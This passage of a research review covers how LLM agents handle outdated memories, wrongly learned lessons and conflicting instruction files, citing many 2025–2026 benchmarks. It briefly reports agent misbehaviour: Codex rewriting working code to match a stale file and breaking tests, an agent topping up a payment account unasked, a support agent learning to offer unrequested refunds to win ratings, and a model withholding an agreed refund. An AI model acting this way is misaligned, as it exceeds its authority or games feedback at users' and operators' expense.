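| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.5 / 9 | 1.5 / 0 | 21.5 / 6.5 | 9.8 |
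| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10.5 / 5.5 | 1.5 / 5 | 8 / 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.5 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 2.6 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
| LiCoMemory | 15.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 22.5 / 4 | 7.6 |
| Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| A-Mem | 13.5 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |
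| CUPMEM | 91 / 89 | 78 / 75 | 32 / 43 | 68.0 |

The first ten rows are language models that read the chat history directly. The last six are memory systems that all used GPT-4o mini, a weak model by 2026 standards. Of the five existing systems, only LightMem did clearly better than GPT-4o mini alone.

The models did not always act on changes they recognised. Qwen3.5 27B recognised 76% of Type I changes but acted on only 39%. The drop was larger when the question assumed the old fact was still true. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of Type I changes when asked directly, but rejected the false premise in only 30% of the same scenarios. People's questions often contain such assumptions. Someone who has just moved, for example, may well ask about "my commute" out of habit.

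Chao and colleagues traced LightMem's failures to particular steps. LightMem retrieved the new evidence for 67.8% of the weekend-style questions, but 78.6% of its answers to those questions were still wrong. The problem began when it stored the new evidence. In 60.5% of cases, the old entry was among the three it recalled for comparison, but it classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. Both versions stayed in the store, with no indication of which was current.

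Some of the benchmark's expected answers are debatable. In one Type II example, a user who had grown used to life in Portland mentions that dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors, where they found it in a boot. The benchmark counts this as evidence that the user has left Portland, but the user could have been on holiday. Such ambiguity could explain part of the gap between the two types, but not Gemini's trouble with false premises, because Gemini had resolved most of the same scenarios correctly when asked directly.

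### Scores for later models

In *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, Sun and He (2026) ran all 400 scenarios with Claude Sonnet 5, and it scored 39.5%. Their set-up was harder in one respect, because the model saw only short excerpts chosen by a search program, and the excerpts contained both the old and the new evidence in just 58% of scenarios. Sonnet 5 was again weakest on false premises, rejecting 21.5% for Type I and 12.5% for Type II. However, it acted on updates slightly more often than it recognised them when asked, as Claude Opus 4.6 had on Type II. The weakness on false premises is therefore more consistent across models than the gap between recognising updates and acting on them.

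*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Type II scenarios to an agent that rejoins a team after an absence. With the best of the simpler memory methods, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70%, Qwen3.5 122B 30% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 27%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, but they show that results depend heavily on the model.

*Towards Proactive Detection of User-Side Implicit Conflicts in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) also found low scores on other conversations. The 16 models it tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, pointed out an average of only 19.8% of the implicit conflicts in what users had said. None of these studies covers the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so current agents may do better.

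### Judging conflicts when new information arrives

CUPMEM, the last system in the table, is the STALE team's own repair. It looks for conflicts as soon as new information arrives, before anyone has asked a question that depends on it. After the request about electricity in Portland, it would work roughly as follows:

1. Extract the possible change, which is that the user's home may now be Portland.
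2. Find the entries about the user's home, and also those in areas that a move often affects, such as commuting and regular activities.
3. Ask a language model to decide whether to keep each entry, mark it stale, replace it, or mark the current value as unknown.
4. Answer later questions on the basis of the active entries. Stale entries serve only as history, and an unknown value prevents the assistant from falling back on the old one.

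In the example, the home entry would change to Portland, and the model might mark the commute as unknown, since the user could have found a new job or started working from home.

With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, CUPMEM raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. Most of the gain came from recognising changes and rejecting false premises. CUPMEM acted on the update in only 32% of Type I scenarios and 43% of Type II, so storing correct labels did not ensure that the model used them.

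The same team designed both the benchmark and the repair, so Xiong and colleagues' independent rerun is valuable. On 60 Type II episodes with a Qwen model, CUPMEM scored 80.6% overall and 75% on acting, compared with 33% overall for the best of three methods that used fewer tokens. A stronger model seems to make better use of the labels. But CUPMEM used about two million tokens per episode, nine times as many as those three methods. TRACE, which checks old entries only when an agent returns to a task, scored 58.9% with a quarter of CUPMEM's tokens. On a different benchmark, where users stated replacements explicitly, TRACE gave no consistent benefit.

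Sun and He check the assistant's draft answer instead of its stored memories. Their first check looks for outdated claims in the draft. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, it caught the outdated belief in 88% of drafts answering direct questions and in all drafts answering questions with a false premise. It caught only 38% on open requests, because a list of weekend walks around Seattle need not state that the user lives there. Sun and He therefore added a second check that lists what has changed about the user and tests whether the draft fits each current value.

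The full method raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 39.5% to 73.6%. It acted on the update in 80.5% of Type I scenarios and 75.5% of Type II. It also rewrote 80% of answers in conversations without a conflict, mostly by adding unnecessary questions. A version that made only definite corrections rewrote 3% of those answers and still scored 72.3%. On a separate benchmark of changing preferences, the full method raised accuracy from 30.8% to 45.8%, but a simpler check achieved most of that gain. On another, harder set of 120 scenarios, the method gave no improvement.

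### Following dependencies

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, handle cascading invalidation by following recorded links. PACMI stores entries in a graph whose links show which entries support others and which entries later decisions used. When new evidence arrives, a language model judges which entries it directly replaces. Ordinary code then follows the links and gives each entry one of four labels.

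| Entry | Link | Label after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Home: Seattle | Directly replaced | Superseded |
| Commute: 20 minutes by bicycle | Supported by the home entry | Needs verification |
| Gym: on the cycle route home | Chosen because of the commute | Historical only |
| Classes: prefers evenings | None | Active |

The labels affect how readily PACMI retrieves an entry. PACMI doesn't erase anything, so the assistant can still say where the user used to live. Before the assistant answers, a separate step checks whether the question assumes something PACMI has marked as superseded.

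Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 cases of their own, each with six stored memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions. PACMI answered 99% of the 300 questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. All of the difference came from questions with a false premise.

Following the links contributed little to that result. Without it, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.0574). Removing the check for false premises did far more damage, lowering accuracy to 83%. Each case had only six memories, so the five retrieved entries shown to the model nearly always included the new evidence, and the model could often work out the consequences itself. Links might matter more in a store of thousands of entries, but the experiment didn't test one that large.

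The researchers also gave PACMI links they had annotated by hand. Nobody annotates an ordinary user's remarks about cycling and gyms, so an agent would have to infer the links, which Wang and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

They present PACMI as a descendant of truth maintenance, and it does resemble Doyle's system, which withdraws a conclusion when the recorded reasons for it fail. PACMI's labels are more informative than Doyle's "in" and "out", since "needs verification" suits a commute that may have changed. But PACMI is cruder when an entry has more than one reason. Suppose the user also chose the gym because a friend works there, and the friend has since moved to Portland to run its new branch. Doyle's system would keep the gym entry because one of its reasons still holds. PACMI's procedure would downgrade the entry if any link led back to a superseded one. Every case in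 the benchmark had the same single chain of links, so this situation never arose.

Doyle's links are also more trustworthy, because the reasoning program records its reason when it draws a conclusion. A language model that infers links afterwards has to guess why the user chose the gym. It may miss the connection with the commute and leave the entry active, or invent a connection between the move and the preference for evening classes, which makes the assistant doubt something that is still true.

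Asking the model to cite its evidence when it writes an entry brings it closer to Doyle's method, but *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that citations miss many changes. In one example, a model uses calendar records to compile a stored list of a user's important contacts. Suppose "important" means at least three meetings in the past month, and the list cites the user's meetings with Ana and Ben. When the user meets Chloé for the third time, the list becomes wrong, although none of the cited records has changed. In tests with simulated users, links built from the model's citations missed 16.9% of changed items after ordinary revisions to the records. When some of the definitions changed, the links caught everything the change itself caused but missed later developments, which made up 32.4% of all changed items.

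A truth maintenance system could in principle record that the list holds only while nobody else has had three meetings, since Doyle's reasons can include statements that must stay "out", but somebody would have to think of that condition in advance. The opposite approach is to recheck an entry whenever anything changes in its source, such as the calendar. In Xu and colleagues' tests, this missed almost nothing but triggered a recheck of over 99% of the items that hadn't changed.

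Detecting a change is of little use if the model can't work out the new value. With the small model Qwen3.5 9B, a memory system that never detected changes gave the right value for 7.5% of the items affected by a change of definition. Another system detected nearly all the changes and had the model derive the values again, but got 6.7% right. Stronger models were much better at deriving the values. Given all the relevant records after ordinary revisions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 derived 94.4% and 91.7% of the affected values correctly, compared with 36.8% for Qwen3.5 9B.

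### When the agent is wrong about what is stale

Any of these methods will sometimes label a correct entry as stale. Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, measured the effect of such errors by controlling how often the labels were wrong. With perfect labels, leaving out stale entries raised the accuracy of three models by 19 to 23 percentage points. When each label had a 50% chance of being wrong, leaving out entries labeled stale lowered accuracy by about 18 points compared with keeping every entry and using no labels.

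Filtering errors that removed current entries did more harm than errors that left stale ones in. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and an error rate of 20%, filtering still improved accuracy by 18 points when the errors left stale entries in. When the errors removed current entries, the improvement was only about 5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A model given both "lives in Seattle" and "lives in Portland" may still choose the correct one, but it can't do so if the correct entry has been removed.

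Keeping an entry and marking it as stale avoids that loss, though a wrong mark can still mislead the agent. In Vinayaka's test with GPT-4o mini, labelling every entry and removing none improved results by 16 points when the labels were right and worsened them by 12 when the labels were least reliable. Marking also keeps earlier facts available. Wang and colleagues tested a method in which a language model rewrote outdated entries in place. It answered only 42% of questions about earlier facts correctly, while PACMI answered all of them correctly.

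## Do agents learn wrong lessons and keep following them?

Agents often write lessons that misstate why a task succeeded or failed, and they tend to repeat what they did in similar earlier cases, including their mistakes. One study examined tasks that an agent solved reliably without memory but failed with it. About half of those failures traced back to a memory entry the agent had followed. Accumulated lessons can still improve performance a good deal, but the same method can produce helpful lessons one time and harmful ones the next.

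This section covers memory entries that were wrong or too broad when the agent wrote them, not entries that became outdated.

### How one mistake spreads

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that store past tasks with their outputs and retrieve the most similar ones as examples for new tasks. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, a pattern the paper calls experience-following. This helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the error. If the agent then stores the repeated error, its memory holds two bad examples.

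Suppose a doctor asks an agent how many patients had pneumonia last year. The agent writes code that counts hospital admissions, so it counts a patient admitted twice as two patients. It stores the code, reuses it for a question about asthma, and stores that version too. When the doctor then asks about diabetes, the agent retrieves two examples with the same error. R1 couldn't spread an error this way because it didn't write its own rules.

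Some invented numbers show how far this can go. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time when its retrieved example is correct and 30% of the time when it is wrong, and stores every output. If a share f of its examples is correct, the next output will be correct with probability 0.9f + 0.3(1 − f). The share settles where the two are equal:

f = 0.9f + 0.3(1 − f), so f = 0.75

An agent that started with only correct examples would fall from 90% success to 75%, but it would stay at 90% if it stored only its correct outputs.

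Xiong and colleagues tested three agents, mostly with GPT-4o mini as the model:

- EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records.
- AgentDriver plans a car's path over the next few seconds.
- CIC-IoT Agent identifies the type of attack in a sample of network traffic.

Each agent started with 100 or 180 examples and then worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table gives the percentage each got right.

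| What the agent added to its memory | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every output | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Outputs that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Outputs that matched the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with later deletion of unhelpful examples | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Two of the agents did worse when they stored every output than when they added nothing, and the third did almost the same. EHRAgent did worse because its stored mistakes far outnumbered its original examples. It got only 13% of its tasks right, so about 2,000 of the 2,300 outputs it added were wrong. But the agents that added nothing still had their starting examples, so the experiment doesn't show that an empty memory would be better than storing everything.

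To check that the stored errors were the cause, the researchers gave AgentDriver the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's own paths with the correct ones, and performance improved immediately. The performance gap between the two versions widened over more tasks when the agent stored everything, but closed when it stored only good outputs.

The largest gains came from a filter that stood in for a careful human reviewer by comparing each output with the known answer. In real use, an agent usually has no known answer to check against. The language-model filter was more realistic but less dependable. It nearly doubled EHRAgent's accuracy but left AgentDriver below its starting point.

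Whether deletion helped also depended on the reviewer. Once the agent had retrieved an example at least five times, the software deleted it if the agent had done badly, on average, on the tasks where it was used. This helped all three agents when the answer key was used to review their work, but when a language model reviewed it, CIC-IoT Agent's score fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. With a version that deleted only examples that were both unhelpful and rarely used, EHRAgent scored 42.9% with 248 examples instead of about 1,000.

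Xiong and colleagues saw similar trends when they ran AgentDriver with two stronger models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that newer models still copy their own earlier tool calls, even after the tool has changed.

### Tracing failures to an entry

The agents in that study stored whole outputs, but many newer systems store lessons instead. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied how such lessons go wrong. Their agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash, did simulated household chores, science experiments, Minecraft crafting, customer service and everyday tasks in apps. Among the tasks the agent solved in all three runs without memory, they found 355 cases in which it failed with memory.

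A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each failed run with a successful run of the same task. It looked for the point where the two diverged and assigned one of five causes.

| Cause | Failures | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The entry was wrong | 70 | 20% | A false rule about when a lamp task ends |
| The entry was sound but didn't cover this task | 41 | 12% | A lesson about replying to requests for information leads the agent to send a text nobody asked for |
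| The agent misused a sound entry | 45 | 13% | A note that an order's items can change only once leads the agent to assume that the address can change repeatedly |
| The agent overlooked a better entry | 28 | 8% | The agent follows a rule about finding contacts, ignores one about reading every page of results, and misses a friend |
| No link to memory | 171 | 48% | The agent tops up a payment account without being asked |

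The first four causes, in which the agent followed an entry, account for 52% of the failures. Many of the other failures may have had nothing to do with memory, since agents behave differently from run to run. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it had solved in most of its earlier runs.

The 52% is uncertain because the judge relied on the agent's written reasoning and on whether its actions matched an entry's instructions, and neither proves that the entry caused the failure. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, provides some support. It reports 115 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without memory, and manual inspection found that memory had visibly shaped the faulty decision in each one.

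The type of entry also mattered. ExpeL, which writes general rules, had 101 of the 355 failures, and wrong rules caused 31 of those 101. Agent Workflow Memory, which records procedures from successful runs, had 68 failures. Wrong entries caused only two of these, but in another 24 the agent misused a sound procedure or applied it to the wrong task. A procedure that worked once is unlikely to be false, but a general rule also implies a reason why it worked, and that reason can be wrong.

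### A rule that its own source contradicts

One of ExpeL's wrong rules was about tasks where the agent must look at an object under a lamp. According to the rule, the task ends once the lamp is on and the object is beside it, "either on the surface or in your hand", but the agent has to be holding the object.

A run that ExpeL used when it added those words shows the mistake. At turn 4, the agent switched on a lamp that had a pencil next to it on the desk. Nothing happened until turn 8, when the agent picked up the pencil and the task ended.

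Later the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp, a task it could complete without memory. With the rule in its context window, it switched on the lamp, left the vase on the desk and declared the task finished.

The system that writes such rules usually gets only one result for the whole run, success or failure. The pencil run contained several actions and one success, so ExpeL's rule was a guess about which actions mattered. McDermott had better information when he wrote R1's rules, because Digital's experts told him what was wrong with a particular diagram.

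### Keeping the evidence with the lesson

Lee and colleagues built WikiTrace so that an agent can check a lesson against the run it came from. It stores three linked layers:

1. Up to three short lessons from each run, each with a note of when it applies.
2. A summary of why the run seems to have succeeded or failed.
3. The complete record of the run.

The agent starts with all the lessons and a list of the three most similar past runs. Its instructions are to open a lesson's source run when the lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, or when an action fails. In the lamp example, it could have opened the pencil run and seen that the task continued after turn 4.

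Ripple-down rules also keep each rule's original case, but the program compares every new exception with that case. WikiTrace lets the agent decide whether to open a past run. In the simulated text worlds, the agent did so on 22% of easy tasks and 44% of hard ones.

Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. Most of the improvement therefore came from the lessons. The links added 3.2 points and raised the cost per task by about 17%. They also lowered the failure rate on tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, from 6.5% with the lessons alone to 4.5% with WikiTrace. Wrong or out-of-scope entries caused 26 failures with the lessons alone and 13 with WikiTrace.

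The researchers attribute the benefit to the agent's access to the source runs, but only WikiTrace's instructions encouraged the agent to check its lessons. Even in runs where it never opened a source, the WikiTrace agent scored higher than the agent with the lessons alone, and it reported using 19–28% fewer lessons. Some of the benefit may have come from the agent being more suspicious of its memory.

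### Lessons outside their scope

Checking a lesson against the run it came from can show that it was false, but may not help if the lesson was true in that run and false elsewhere. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives an example from a puzzle game in which the player must bring two markers together. The action that brings them together on level 4 moves them apart on level 5, and the direction reverses again on level 6. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 carried the level 4 direction into level 5, and nothing in the record of level 4 could have shown that it would be wrong there.

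Compton and Jansen found the same weakness in expert rules, which can omit a condition that has never varied. The thyroid expert didn't mention illness until two patients differed in it. Similarly, Opus had no reason to note the level number until the controls reversed.

The repairs were similar too. In two of the runs, Opus rewrote its program to make the direction a setting it chose each time. On level 6 in those runs, it tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. In the third run, it only replaced the old direction with the new one, and it failed again on level 6.

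Unlike a rule interpreter, a language model can detect that a lesson doesn't suit the task, but it often fails to. In *MemDev-Bench*, the most common failure was applying an old solution to the wrong component or stage of the work, even after the agent had found the right files. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes coding agents that were misled by superficially similar memories from other kinds of programming, and others whose work passed their own remembered checks but didn't meet the task's requirements.

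Memory can badly hurt an agent's performance when two tasks look alike but have opposite goals. *STRATA* (2026) describes science tasks that an agent solved without memory. When given a memory of concrete procedures, the agent retrieved a procedure for the opposite goal, followed it exactly, and scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. Adding links with warnings about opposite procedures raised the average science score from 78.7 to 89.8 when people placed the links, and to 96.7 when a program did.

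### When success teaches the wrong thing

*Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write "playbooks" of lessons and read them before each new task. One playbook included a rule to always give a non-empty answer when closing a task, but many of the tasks called for no answer. With this and similar rules in its context, Qwen3.8 27B gave an unwanted answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without the rules.

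The model that reviewed the runs labelled this rule helpful 123 times and never harmful. The runs showed that the agent had followed the rule, but not how the same task would have gone without it, so a bad lesson can survive this kind of review for a long time.

An agent can also learn a bad lesson from a correct answer. In an experiment in *Hippo* (2026), an agent had to find code projects with more than 100 stars to which a user had contributed, but there were none. The model writing the lesson could see the reference answer, "N/A", and advised giving that answer if no project passed the threshold. On three related tasks where such projects did exist, the agent answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each. After the developers hid the reference answer and excluded lucky successes, the new lesson described how to sort the projects and check their stars, and every attempt succeeded. The developers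 made both changes together, so it isn't clear which one mattered.

Agents sometimes learn the wrong lesson because their measure of success is flawed. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, describe a customer-service agent that learns from its ratings that refunds please people and starts offering them unasked. They tested seven models on 40 cases with past actions and ratings in memory. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time chose what had earned good ratings over what served the user or the company. The researchers had written these histories themselves, and Xu and colleagues found that agents can behave quite differently with their own histories.

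### Where accumulated lessons helped

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports clear gains from lessons that an agent wrote without an answer key. The agent started with an empty memory and worked through 684 website tasks. After each task, a language model judged whether the agent had succeeded, and the agent wrote down general strategies from its successes and warnings from its failures. It retrieved the most relevant of these for later tasks.

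| Model | Success without memory | Success with ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 46.3% |

The agent also needed fewer steps with all three models. It improved even though it kept something from every task, like the agents that stored everything in the earlier experiment. One likely reason is that it first tried to separate successes from failures, so a failed run became a warning instead of an example to copy. Its models were also stronger than GPT-4o mini, and it was compared with an empty memory instead of a bank of ready-made examples.

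The tasks matter too, since lessons seem to help most when the agent has room to improve and the new tasks resemble the old ones. In tests by Lee and colleagues, an adapted version of ReasoningBank raised the score on one set of crafting tasks from 72.3 to 84.7. But scores fell from 94.4 to 92.1 on household tasks, and from 72.7 to 70.7 on tasks that required apps absent from the training runs.

A strong agent may gain less from stored experience. Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues (2026) found in *REM* that the same stored experience helped mid-level coding agents but made the strongest perform worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not improve with summaries or full records of past runs, even when the researchers supplied the most relevant run. Its success rate rose from 24.9% to 27.6% with a short document organised by stages of the repair, which gave further detail only if the agent got stuck,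 but that difference could be due to chance.

Results can vary widely even when the model and the tasks stay the same. Pham and colleagues had Qwen3.8 27B write three playbooks from the same app tasks in different orders. The model scored 78.4 without a playbook and 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0 with the three playbooks. On household tasks, one of its playbooks raised the score from 74.9 to 97.5.

Their remedy is to test the lessons by experiment. They sort a playbook into eight blocks of related lessons and, on each practice task, include or omit every block at random. The effect of a block is then:

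effect = average success with the block − average success without it

The researchers keep the blocks with a positive effect, then compare the shortened playbooks with the full ones and with no playbook on fresh practice runs. Over 19 combinations of model, memory system and task, the shortened playbooks scored 66.9 on average, compared with 55.5 for full playbooks and 54.1 for none. When the system chose lessons by its own ratings, the average was 53.8. The experiment requires many practice tasks with a measurable result, and it works best when those tasks resemble the agent's real work.

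## What happens when stored memories and instructions multiply and conflict?

Agents rarely stop when entries contradict each other. They follow one of them, but it is hard to predict which. In a 2026 test of three kinds of conflict, none of the nine models handled all three well. Coding agents usually followed an outdated instruction file instead of the actual code, but researchers reversed this by adding one sentence. Models can now follow many more simple instructions at once than they could in 2025, although several recent models seldom followed 40 varied rules without an error.

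### How a model settles a conflict

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reproduces part of a real instruction file in which one line gives packages/ui/components as the folder for new interface components and another gives packages/components. If these were two of R1's rules, its conflict resolution procedure would pick the same one whenever the same situation arose, and an engineer who knew the procedure could predict which.

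A language model has no such procedure. It computes its next step from text that includes both lines, the user's request, the other instructions and any code it has read. The agent may follow the first line or the more detailed one, or it may check which folder already holds the components, which is more sensible than anything R1 could have done. But a small change elsewhere in the text could change what the agent does, and it may act differently on a second run of the same task.

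Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, explain that developers train models to rank instructions from the system's maker and the user above anything a tool returns, such as the contents of a web page. This protects against prompt injection, in which someone hides commands in text that the agent will read. The ranking doesn't settle a conflict between two lines of the same instruction file, because both have the same rank. In a conflict between the file and the project's code, it favours the file, because the agent's software presents the file as an instruction and the code as tool output.

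To test this, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file required one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require Python's print command for progress messages while the code used the logging module. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex, running GPT-6 Sol, each added a feature to every project. Each feature involved four or five choices on which the file and the code disagreed. About 90% of the choices matched the file and 4% matched the code. Claude Code pointed out the disagreement in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

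The researchers then added a sentence to the user's own instruction file that gave existing code precedence over documentation and asked the agent to report any disagreement. With this sentence, 91% of choices matched the code, and the tests passed in every run. Stating the order of precedence made the agents more predictable, which is also what Digital wanted from RIME. But in all 40 projects, the project's file was the outdated source. A team that had just written a new convention into its file but hadn't yet converted its code would want the opposite rule.

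*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) reports an experiment in which contradicting an instruction had no detectable effect on how often Claude Code followed it. One file required the agent to begin every function with a particular comment, on the grounds that an audit system needed it. A second file contained other information about the project and, in some sessions, a rule against comments inside functions. The agent added the required comment to 64.1% of functions in sessions with that rule and 63.7% in sessions without it. The stated reason may have helped the first instruction prevail. Even without the contradiction, the agent left the comment out of more than a third of functions. Compliance ranged from 45% to 84% depending on the task and tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session.

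### Instruction files in real projects

Outright contradictions between instructions seem uncommon. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) compares 386 pairs of matching sections from different instruction files. About 84% of the pairs gave the same or compatible guidance, and no pair contained an explicit contradiction. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, an automatic search flagged 28 possible conflicts within files, and a manual check confirmed 16 of them.

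Outdated instructions are probably a bigger problem. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools never changed after someone first saved them. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a check of 356 repositories, which found that 23.0% had instruction files referring to code that no longer existed. By contrast, *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes files that grow through frequent small additions and risk becoming logs that nobody reorganises. The studies covered different projects, so both patterns may be real. Either can leave old lines in place, since people can add to a file without rereading it.

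*Codified Context* (2026) describes a project whose combat specification still referred to data fields that the developers had replaced. The agent followed the specification and routed damage calculations through the old fields. Its code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. A program now warns the agent at the start of a session if part of the code has changed but the document describing it has not.

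Instruction files have had little measurable effect on whether agents complete their tasks. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from projects whose developers had written instruction files. The developers' files raised success by 2.4% on average. Model-written files lowered it by 0.5% on the tasks from popular projects and by 2% on the others. Any of these differences could be due to chance. The model-written files raised costs by 20–23%, and the developers' files by up to 19%.

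The agents generally followed the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python software, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more of the project, which helps explain the extra cost. Overviews of the project did not help them find the relevant code sooner. The study measured success by running tests, so it would not have counted benefits such as code that follows a team's naming conventions.

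In a smaller experiment, reported in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex on up to 17 tasks without instructions, with the full instruction file, and with notes they could open when needed. Success rates were similar in all three conditions, though with so few tasks the experiment could have missed even a large effect. In the near misses Khatri inspected, the agents had made programming errors or poor design choices that more knowledge of the project would not have prevented.

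One project's file did save time, because it included a warning that the full test suite took over 20 minutes, which Claude Code could otherwise learn only by waiting for the suite to run. With the file, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 24% sooner.

### Conflicts between a request and the evidence

An agent may also have to choose between what a user says and what its records show. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KC-Bench*, tested this with 238 simulated tasks of three kinds:

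- Common knowledge (71 tasks): the user asks for the import tariff on sushi on the basis that sushi comes from Korea. The agent should correct the mistake before calculating anything.
- Identity (93 tasks): a shop customer gives an email address that matches an account and a name that doesn't. The agent should resolve the mismatch before it reveals or changes anything.
- Old and current records (74 tasks): the user asks the assistant to contact someone on a number that the records show is no longer in use. The agent should compare the contact list with the contact's history before sending anything.

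To succeed, the agent had to identify the conflict explicitly and avoid exposing or changing protected information at any point. A language model graded each run, and people checked the grades. The table gives the success rate after that check.

| Model | Common knowledge | Identity | Old and current records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 54 | 62 | 66 |
| MiniMax M3 | 68 | 38 | 67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45 | 73 | 57 |
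| GPT-5.1 | 41 | 51 | 62 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 51 | 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 18 | 65 | 70 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 38 | 46 | 34 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 51 | 19 | 38 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 | 12 | 23 |

A model's score on one kind of conflict did not reliably predict its score on another. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest on conflicts between old and current records and lowest on conflicts involving common knowledge. On questions about where historical figures were born, the agents began to reason correctly once the simulated user sounded less sure of the wrong answer, so ignorance doesn't seem to explain the low scores on common knowledge.

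The tasks with old and current records most closely resemble a conflict between memory entries. Some models, including GPT-5.1, at first correctly concluded that a phone number was out of use, then used it when the user insisted. An expert system wouldn't have given in, but it also couldn't have responded to a user who had good reason to insist.

These results come from one run per model on each task and don't cover the strongest models of late 2026. Every task contained a conflict, so the scores don't measure how often an agent would report a conflict that doesn't exist, which can do as much harm as missing a real one. For identity checks, Lyu and colleagues recommend that ordinary software enforce the rule regardless of the model's output.

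### Correct values that agents did not use

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) measured whether memory changes what an agent does and what drawbacks it has. In one of their scenarios, a customer and a support agent agree on a partial refund but leave it for later. In a second session, they change the amount. In a third, the customer asks for the refund without repeating the figure. The current amount appears only in the earlier conversations, so an agent without memory always fails.

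The researchers compared five kinds of memory on tasks in customer support, IT operations and personal assistance, with GPT-4.1 mini as the agent. The success rates below are for tasks in which a fact had changed. The costs include memory maintenance and are for the easiest support tasks.

| Memory | Success across the three areas | Cost per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $0.46 |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 75–100% | $0.66 |
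| Similarity search over past sessions | 35–70% | $0.73 |
| Summary that a model rewrites after each session | 70–100% | $0.95 |
| Fact store plus similarity search | 50–80% | $1.11 |
| Full record of past sessions | 95–100% | $1.26 |

Similarity search put the correct current value in the agent's context in 55 tasks, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The success rates imply 60 such tasks in all, so the search missed the value in about five. The agent had the value but failed to use it in 25 tasks, or perhaps somewhat fewer, because the automatic check sometimes overlooked a value that the agent had reformatted.

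In many of these failures, the old and new values appeared together with nothing to show which was newer. The agent then averaged them, asked the user, or chose the old one. The full record avoided this problem because its order showed which value came last, and the fact store avoided it by deleting the old value. Adding similarity search to the fact store brought the old values back, so the combination did worse than the fact store alone.

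Similarity search was also less predictable, with success rates on updated facts in customer support ranging from 45% to 90% in repeated runs with GPT-4.1 mini. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75% on such tasks with similarity search and 100% with either the fact store or the summary. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 75% even with the full record because, although it quoted the correct refund, it sometimes declined to pay it without a supervisor's approval. It declined because the only evidence for the new amount was the customer's word. Asking for approval may be the right decision in a real shop.

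The researchers also planted stale records in the customer-support memories. When 30% of records were stale, the combined system's success rate fell by 25 percentage points. The fact store's rate fell by 20 points, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding contradictory or irrelevant records had only small effects.

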